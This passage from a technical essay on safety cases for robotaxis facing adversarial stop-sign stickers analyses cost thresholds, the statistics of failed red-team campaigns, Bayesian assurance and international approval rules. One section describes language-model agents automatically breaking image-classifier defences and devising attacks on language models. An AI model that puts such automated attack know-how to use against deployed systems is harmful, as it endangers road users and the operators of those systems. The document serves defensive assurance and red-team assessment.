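One option is to set the threshold at the attacker's gain, so that the attack is never profitable. Schechter and Smith do this for theft, where the value of the loot gives a starting point. Making a car miss a stop sign gives the attacker nothing to sell, but an attacker could demand money for not using a sticker. Grounding the fleet of 5,000 taxis costs about $1.2 million a day. If there is a 5% chance that the operator would pay that much, the expected gain is $60,000, which is more than the $50,050 cost of a single demonstration. At 4%, the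 expected gain falls to $48,000 and the attacker would lose money on average. Nobody can estimate that chance to within one percentage point. Schneier on Security's *Economics of Information Security* describes Schechter's attempt to model remote attackers as economists model burglars, and notes that many of the variables are hard to determine and change rapidly.

A regulator could instead set a fixed sum, such as $10,000. Every company would face the same rule, and nobody would have to know what attackers want. But $10,000 is a lot for a teenager and very little for a government, and the figure doesn't show how many people would spend it. The rule also treats all attacks alike, however much harm they do. Dividing the cost by the expected number of crashes corrects that. With a 0.75% risk of arrest, using a published sticker costs $425:

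| Time until the taxis avoid the sign | Expected crashes | Attacker's cost per crash |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 | $121 |
| One hour | 0.02 | $21,250 |

A threshold per crash gives the developer credit for a quick response, which a threshold per attack does not.

The developer can also compare the attack with the cheapest existing way to cause the same harm. If the attack hides a stop sign from the vehicle, the cheapest alternative is probably to take the sign down. People who want to cause a crash at a junction can already do this, so an attack that costs them more should add few attackers. Like GAMAB, this comparison uses an existing risk as the standard. The developer doesn't have to estimate the attacker's gain, because it is the same for both methods if the harm is the same.

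The comparison works less well if the new attack is more anonymous, can be launched remotely, or is easier to repeat. Suppose that removing a sign costs $50 in tools and time, and that the 4% risk of arrest adds $2,000, for a total of $2,050. Suppose also that a remote attack displays a pattern on hacked advertising screens. Its invented costs are $50,000 to develop and $1 per screen, with no risk of arrest.

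| Attack | Once | Each of 1,000 | With a published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the sign | $2,050 | $2,050 | $2,050 |
| Sticker, 4% risk of arrest | $52,050 | $2,100 | $2,050 |
| Sticker, 0.75% risk of arrest | $50,425 | $475 | $425 |
| Pattern on hacked screens | $50,001 | $51 | $1 |

If putting up a sticker is as risky as removing a sign, the sticker is never cheaper, even after publication. If putting it up is quicker and attracts less attention, the sticker is cheaper from the 31st use. The screens are cheaper from the 25th use, and they also remove the visits that limit the size of a campaign.

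Removing a sign and putting a sticker on it may also do different harm. Passers-by may report a missing sign, whereas a sticker can look like ordinary graffiti. Someone who wants to discredit the taxi company would prefer the sticker even if it cost more, because it fools only the taxis. The developer should therefore compare the total cost, the time spent at the sign, the chance of being seen, the number of sites one person can reach and the resulting crashes.

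### Attackers who seek no profit

The strongest evidence against a cost threshold is that people have already burned and slashed robotaxis and, as far as anyone knows, earned nothing from it. Schechter and Smith assume thieves who avoid expected losses, and contrast them with terrorists. Littlewood and colleagues list satisfaction, revenge and curiosity among an attacker's rewards, and none of these has a market price. Even when criminals want money, the factors behind their decisions remain unclear and unquantified, according to Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study their choices.

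But people who seek no profit still have limited money and patience. Cheap lasers, for example, may have encouraged people to point them at aircraft, although few can have expected to earn anything from it. Raising the cost of an attack probably means fewer such people try it, even though no particular sum would stop them all. A cost threshold can therefore support a claim about which attacks are easily affordable, but not a claim that nobody will attack. It offers little protection against a hostile government or a well-funded group.

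### When software designs the attack

The $50,000 for development mostly pays for expert work, and software agents based on language models have begun to do similar work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave such agents the code of published defences for image classifiers and asked them to produce altered images that defeated each one. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent broke 11 of 51 defences as researchers had released them. Another agent broke 18 of 24 defences that teachers had rewritten as exercises.

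Running the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Even at the highest price, a success rate of 11 in 51 means about $17 for each broken defence. This excludes the work of building the agent and getting old research code to run, and the researchers could not get most of that code to run. The attacks made small changes to digital images and were not printed or tested from a moving vehicle.

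The results date from March 2025, so 11 of 51 is a poor guide to what current agents can do. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had devised algorithms for attacking language models that beat more than 30 published ones, mostly by recombining them. Attacking a language model is quite different from altering a road sign, but designing a sticker for a sign also involves adapting known methods to a new detector.

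Suppose automation cuts the development cost of the sticker from $50,000 to $500. A single attack then costs $550, which is below the $10,000 threshold even for a designer who attacks only once. For someone who uses the design 1,000 times, the cost per attack falls much less, from $100 to $50.50, and someone who copies a published pattern still pays $50. Automation reduces the development cost, which publication would have removed anyway. For now, the attacker still has to print the sticker, drive to the junction and risk arrest.

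A developer should therefore count the cost of developing an attack as zero from the start, much as Breier and Hou would score a chip attack by the effort needed to repeat it. The estimate should include only the cost of each use, which a new AI model or a leaked file changes far less than the development cost.

### A cost claim that an assessor can check

Excluding development costs, the claim for the taxis might be that no printed attack known at release costs the attacker less than $10,000 per expected crash. One sticker attack below that cost would refute the claim. Before release, an assessor can buy the materials, time volunteers putting up stickers on a test track, and measure how quickly the operator reroutes the taxis.

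Assessors would disagree about the risk of arrest. With a response within an hour, the cost per expected crash is $2,500 if they ignore that risk, $21,250 if they put it at 0.75% and $102,500 if they put it at 4%. The claim fails at the lowest figure and holds easily at the others. The developer could avoid the dispute by counting only the $50 that an assessor can measure. To reach $10,000 per expected crash, the chance of a crash from each sticker would then have to be at most 0.5%, so the fleet would have to start avoiding the sign after a single taxi had missed it. That target is demanding, but assessors could agree on whether the fleet met it.

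Comparing the sticker attack with sign removal doesn't require a dollar figure. Volunteers can put up a sticker and unscrew a sign while observers record how long each takes and how visible it is. The sticker would probably be quicker. If so, the developer can't claim that the attack is no easier than removing the sign, and has to make the taxis withstand it.

If a claim already assumes that the attacker gets a known pattern for free, publishing that pattern doesn't invalidate the claim. A new pattern that works at more signs might, and so might a cheap ready-made laser if the claim covers lidar. Prices also fall without any publication that an engineer would notice, so the developer should state the price of each item in the calculation and the price at which the claim lapses, and check current prices against them at fixed intervals.

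## Testing and assessing the finished argument

An assessor can check the price of a sticker from receipts. Many of the developer's other claims depend on failed attacks on the taxis, and the assessor has to decide how strongly those attacks support the claims.

### What 20 failed campaigns prove

Suppose 20 independent teams each spend 1,000 hours trying to design a sticker that hides a stop sign on more than 1% of approaches, and none succeeds. If every campaign has the same chance p of success, the earlier calculation for quiet years also gives the 95% upper bound on p:

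(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

At an assumed $100 an hour, the campaigns have cost $2 million, and the developer still can't rule out a 14% chance that the next one succeeds. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 failed campaigns and $30 million.

The failure of short campaigns does not show that a 10,000-hour campaign would fail. A team might need 3,000 hours just to understand the detector, in which case every short campaign would fail but every long one might succeed. If the developer assumes that each hour has the same chance of success, the upper bound on the chance that a 10,000-hour campaign succeeds is 78%, which is too high to be useful. The failures also provide no evidence about whether an attack that none of the teams thought of would work.

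The calculation works only if the teams are independent. If all 20 start from the same published attack and the same code, they will probably fail for the same reason, and the developer's evidence will be closer to that from one campaign than from 20. The upper bound after one failed campaign is 95%.

### Effort, teams and stopping rules

When a team stops without success, the developer knows that it needed more than 1,000 hours but not how many more. Statisticians call such data censored. Suppose two of the 20 teams had succeeded, after 300 and 700 hours, and the other 18 had stopped at 1,000. The developer could calculate the mean effort in three ways:

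| Method | Calculation | Mean effort |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the successful campaigns | 1,000 ÷ 2 | 500 hours |
| Treat every stop as a success | 19,000 ÷ 20 | 950 hours |
| Divide all the hours by the number of successes | 19,000 ÷ 2 | 9,500 hours |

The estimate of 9,500 hours is right if the chance of success per hour is constant, as in Littlewood and colleagues' simplest model of effort to breach. It is also the estimate most favourable to the developer, so an assessor should look at when the successes came. Successes at 900 and 950 hours would suggest that many of the other teams stopped shortly before they would have succeeded.

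The estimate also requires teams to stop for reasons unrelated to their progress. Stopping after a fixed budget of 1,000 hours meets that condition, but ending a campaign because the stickers have begun to work does not. The assessor can ask for the stopping date in each contract and for a list of the ideas each team had not yet tried.

A developer can also distort the result by choosing when to stop the whole programme. Suppose the developer retrains the detector after each successful attack and restarts the count, but the retraining doesn't help and each campaign keeps its 14% chance of success. On average, it would take about 137 campaigns, including 19 successful ones, to get 20 failed campaigns in a row. The last 20 results would look the same as those of a developer whose first 20 campaigns all failed. Few companies would pay human teams for 137 campaigns, but software agents that cost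 a few dollars per attempt make this cheap. The assessor therefore needs the record of every campaign, including those against earlier versions of the detector.

The 14% bound applies only to teams like the ones that tried. The teams need to know how the defence works, because an adaptive attacker will learn about it. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, point out that a transparent safety argument gives attackers a blueprint of a system's weaknesses. The developer should therefore give the teams the safety case as well as a copy of the detector. If only the teams without the safety case fail, the test has mostly measured the company's ability to keep it secret.

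An assessor can test the teams by giving them an older detector with a known weakness. If the teams find that weakness only half the time, their failures against the new detector provide about half as much evidence, and the bound for a fully competent team is closer to 28%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 14% bound doesn't account for anything the developer knew before the campaigns, such as a certificate covering most of the signs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that classical confidence describes the test. If the true chance were higher than the bound, a result this good would occur at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true figure is below 14%.

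A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for the claim, but the assessor first has to state a prior, a belief about the chance of success before seeing the results. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible value of that chance, which is more than anyone knows about a new defence against sticker attacks. When the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor had to guess.

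Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Zhao and others have developed, requires only a partial belief. The assessor might be 50% confident that a campaign's chance of success is at most 1%. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the developer. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the chance is at most ε. If n campaigns have all failed, the probability that the chance is at most some larger value p is at least:

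θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the simplest case of a theorem by Zhao and colleagues. The least favourable prior puts all the optimistic belief at exactly ε and all the rest just above p, where a string of failed campaigns does the least to rule out the pessimistic view. With ε at 1% and 20 failed campaigns, the results are:

| Confidence before the campaigns that the chance is at most 1% | Confidence afterwards that it is at most 14% | Confidence afterwards that it is at most 2% |
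|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 12% |
| 50% | 94% | 55% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

Twenty failed campaigns support the modest claim of 14% well, but they barely affect belief in the demanding claim of 2%. The theorem also covers successful campaigns. If one of the 20 succeeds, the 94% in the middle row falls to 11%, assuming that every campaign has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

The assessor still has to justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. Uncertified image defences have a poor record. In two studies, Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues at least partly broke 20 of the 22 they examined. They chose which defences to attack and worked on digital images, so these results aren't a fair sample for road signs. But a developer who wants to start at 90% has to explain why this defence is different,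 and a certificate could provide that explanation.

The method also assumes independent trials with a constant chance of success. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation for miles driven in unchanging conditions, but it is a poorer approximation for attack campaigns, because later teams will have read earlier teams' papers. Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a vehicle whose software or surroundings have changed, but the assessor then needs a justified belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one.

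*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini on "bootstrapping" confidence, in which safe operation on a small scale justifies operation on a larger one. This reasoning is sensible for accidents but weaker for attacks, because 50 taxis offer few targets and an attacker may wait until there are 5,000.

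### A complete argument for the sticker attack

A developer can combine these kinds of evidence into one argument about stickers on stop signs. The top claim is conditional:

*If somebody puts a printed sticker on one stop sign in the service area, the expected number of crashes before the taxis stop relying on that sign is at most 0.02.*

At 0.02 crashes per attack, five attacks a year use up the earlier allowance of one crash in ten years. Six links support the claim:

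| Link | What the developer claims | Evidence before release | The link lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker class | Up to three experts with six months, a copy of the detector and a taxi, or anyone who copies their sticker | Contracts, work logs, results on an older detector | A stronger team publishes a sticker that works |
| Chance of success | The sticker hides a sign on at most 1% of approaches | Failed campaigns, and 300 track passes without a miss | The developer retrains the detector, or any sticker exceeds 1% |
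| Harm per miss | At most one miss in 100 ends in a crash, even at the worst sign | Simulation and traffic counts | The service area or traffic changes |
| Worst site | The taxis pass no sign more than 300 times a day | Route records | Routes change |
| Cost | An attacker pays at least $10,000 per expected crash | Receipts and timed trials | Materials become cheaper |
| Detection and response | The operator's monitoring flags nine misses in ten, and the taxis avoid the sign within an hour of the first flag | Drills with hidden signs | One drill takes longer than an hour |

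The worst sign is three times as busy as the one in the earlier examples, and missing it is twice as likely to cause a crash. The assessment uses its figures because an attacker would choose that sign. If the sticker always worked and nobody responded, there would be three crashes a day at that sign alone.

When all the links hold, the harm is much smaller. Monitoring compares what each taxi detected with the signs on its map. Since it flags nine misses in ten, an average of 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, misses happen up to and including the first one it flags. In the following hour, 12.5 taxis pass and 1% of them miss the sign:

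Misses = 1.11 + (12.5 × 0.01) = 1.24

Crashes = 1.24 ÷ 100 = 0.012

This is within the limit of 0.02.

### Challenging the links

The assessor now checks each link for defeaters, the safety engineering term for reasons to doubt it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend bringing in outsiders explicitly to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

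The cost link fails first. At $50 a sticker and 0.012 crashes per attack, an attacker pays about $4,000 per expected crash, well short of $10,000 unless assessors also count the risk of arrest. The developer can delete this link, because the top claim describes what happens after an attempt, regardless of its cost.

The link about an attack's chance of success is the first whose failure breaks the top claim. Even after 20 failed campaigns, the next team may well find a sticker that works, and on one production car two stickers worked on every run. If a sticker hides the worst sign every time, 13.6 taxis would miss the sign before the others avoid it, raising the expected number of crashes to 0.136. That is seven times the limit, so the fleet could tolerate less than one attack a year.

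More attack campaigns would not repair this. The developer can instead assume that the sticker always works and shorten the response. To stay within 0.02 crashes, no more than two taxis can miss the sign on average, which leaves about four minutes after the first flag. Even the quickest of Waymo's responses to stuck or stalled taxis took 30 minutes, so the response has to be automatic. When monitoring flags a missed sign, a central computer could tell every taxi to stop at that junction because the map shows a sign there. If the message takes a minute to arrive:

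Misses = 1.11 + (12.5 ÷ 60) = 1.32

Crashes = 1.32 ÷ 100 = 0.013

A false flag would do little harm, since the taxis would stop only where they should stop anyway. The top claim now holds for any sticker, regardless of who designed it or what it cost, and three of the six links are no longer needed.

Removing links also makes the argument more believable. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components required 99.3% confidence in each, assuming that all seven had to be true and the doubts were independent. By the same arithmetic, an assessor who was 95% confident in each link would be 74% confident in the original six-link argument and 86% confident in one with three links.

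The weakest remaining link is the detection of missed signs. If monitoring flagged only one miss in 100, as in the earlier example of 20 stickers, about 100 taxis would miss the sign before the first flag, and the expected number of crashes would be one. An assessor can test the monitoring without a working sticker by covering signs or switching off sign detection in software. If monitoring flags all of 29 such misses, the assessor can be 95% confident that it catches at least nine in ten.

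Those tests don't cover a temporary sign at roadworks that isn't on the map, or an attacker who also falsifies the taxi's position. The developer has to exclude both from the claim or add another measure, such as driving more slowly near roadworks. The assessor might also ask why the taxis don't stop at every mapped sign from the start. The developer could answer that maps go out of date, and a taxi that stops where other drivers expect it to continue may cause a rear-end crash. The developer would then have to show that such crashes would do more harm than always stopping would prevent.

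The top claim concerns one sign. If monitoring had to flag each sign separately, stickers on 20 equally bad signs would cause about 0.26 crashes. After the third flagged attack in a month, the taxis should therefore stop at every mapped sign in the city. The assumption of five attacks a year also stops applying at that point.

The argument gives no evidence that there will be at most five attacks a year. Johnson and Kelly suggest using likelihood to decide how much confidence the assurance needs, instead of as a direct measure of risk. An assessor who thinks attacks are likely could require the monitoring to flag 59 misses in a row, which would show that it catches at least 95% of them. Assessors with different guesses about attackers would then disagree about how much testing to require, which is easier to settle.

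### Three kinds of claim compared

The original links used all three alternatives to an attack probability: a bounded attacker, a worst-case limit on harm and a cost threshold. The repaired argument relies mostly on the worst-case limit.

| Test | Bounded attacker, worded as a trial | Worst-case limit | Cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Passes: one working sticker from a team within the bound refutes it | Passes: one successful patch or one failed track test refutes it | Passes: one attack below the stated price refutes it |
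| Timing | Passes, but each new detector needs another long trial | Passes: the developer can repeat the checks on every release | Passes for materials and labour, fails for the risk of arrest |
| Agreement | Partly: assessors may dispute whether the team was good enough | Mostly: assessors may dispute which attacks the limit covers | Fails unless everyone counts only measurable costs |
| Lapse | Partly: a working sticker from any team should end it | Survives new patterns within the set, needs a fallback outside it | Survives copying if development counts as free, ends when prices fall |

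The worst-case limit does best on these tests, but only for attacks that the developer thought to include. In an attack campaign, a team that fails to break the limit may still discover an attack outside it, so the developer should pay for those discoveries too.

### What the approval rules require

The newest international rules center on safety cases. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The vote was on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

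The rules exist in two legal forms. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. It was not yet in force in early October 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The second is a global technical regulation, and countries such as the United States decide whether to write it into their own law. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin says it expects that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text.

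According to Sidley, the draft required the manufacturer to show in a safety case that any residual risk was below the level of "unreasonable risk", but set no numerical performance requirements. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A conditional claim about stickers would fit well in a safety case of this kind.

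The rules are less clear about whether a manufacturer has to make such a claim. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the standard requires a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and to prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. Researchers published the stop-sign attack in 2018, so it is foreseeable, and a competent driver would recognise the sign despite the stickers. On that reading, the manufacturer has to address the attack.

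SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineers' association, would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. For a sticker attack on vehicle perception, the manufacturer has no reliable frequency to use in that analysis.

UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity, which its text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, defines as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A laser aimed at a lidar arguably fits that definition, but a sticker on a sign fits badly because it leaves every component of the taxi intact. The regulation's drafters also said in 2019 that they did not aim to prevent every kind of cyber security event, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

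Reporting rules could leave the same gap. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the vehicle's computers. An operator could decide that an altered sign threatens no such computer and log the missed sign as an ordinary perception error. Authorities may also judge the same evidence differently. A proposed amendment to Regulation 155, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to share their methods and criteria with each other.

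*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Like positive risk balance, this definition lets a low accident rate offset the risk from attacks. The regulation also covers hazards from missed detections, from infrastructure and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" by other road users. An authority would have good grounds to treat the attack as a safety problem because the taxi missed a sign that it was designed to detect, although a developer could argue that sabotage is neither misuse nor error.

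Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The first standard is stricter for stickers, since a careful driver would normally stop. The Act doesn't set a permitted number of successful attacks for either standard.

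Two voluntary documents help developers build the argument. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves most of its technical content to other standards. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt. The number of altered signs flagged in a month would be a suitable indicator for the taxis.

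### Who accepts the remainder

In each system, a person or body allows the vehicle onto the road but does not necessarily accept a stated risk from attackers.

| Rules | Where a sticker attack could fit | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The safety case | The authority that approves the vehicle type |
| UN Regulation 155 | The cybersecurity risk assessment, if the authority counts altered signs | The authority that approves the vehicle type |
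| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Missed detections or foreseeable misuse | The manufacturer declares the vehicle free from unreasonable risk, and the authority approves it |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The comparison with careful and competent drivers | The government authorises the vehicle, and a named company is responsible for how it drives |
| US federal law | Unreasonable risk from a defect | The manufacturer, unless NHTSA orders a recall |
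| ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 | The safety argument and security plan | The developer, because both are voluntary |

If an authority approves the taxis without discussing the assumed limit of five attacks a year, it accepts that limit by default, and pedestrians at the junction bear a risk that nobody has agreed to on the public's behalf. The authority could instead approve the limit in writing, much as a state does with its design basis threat for nuclear sites. The approval would include the service restrictions that apply if attackers exceed the limit, and the operator would report each recognised attack.

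### The same choice in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also have to choose between arguing that an attack is beyond the attacker's ability and arguing that it is unlikely. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which argues that a model cannot give cyber attackers significant help, even without safeguards. They set no numerical limit on risk because they thought nobody could reliably evaluate one for frontier AI.

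Goemans and colleagues divide attackers into classes of people, such as technical non-experts, and test whether the model lets one class perform as well as the next. For new kinds of attack, which no test can anticipate, they rely on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for responding. The taxi developer needs the same three things when somebody publishes a new sticker attack. But a taxi company can tell its whole fleet to stop at a junction, whereas a developer who has released a model for anyone to download can't effectively take it back.
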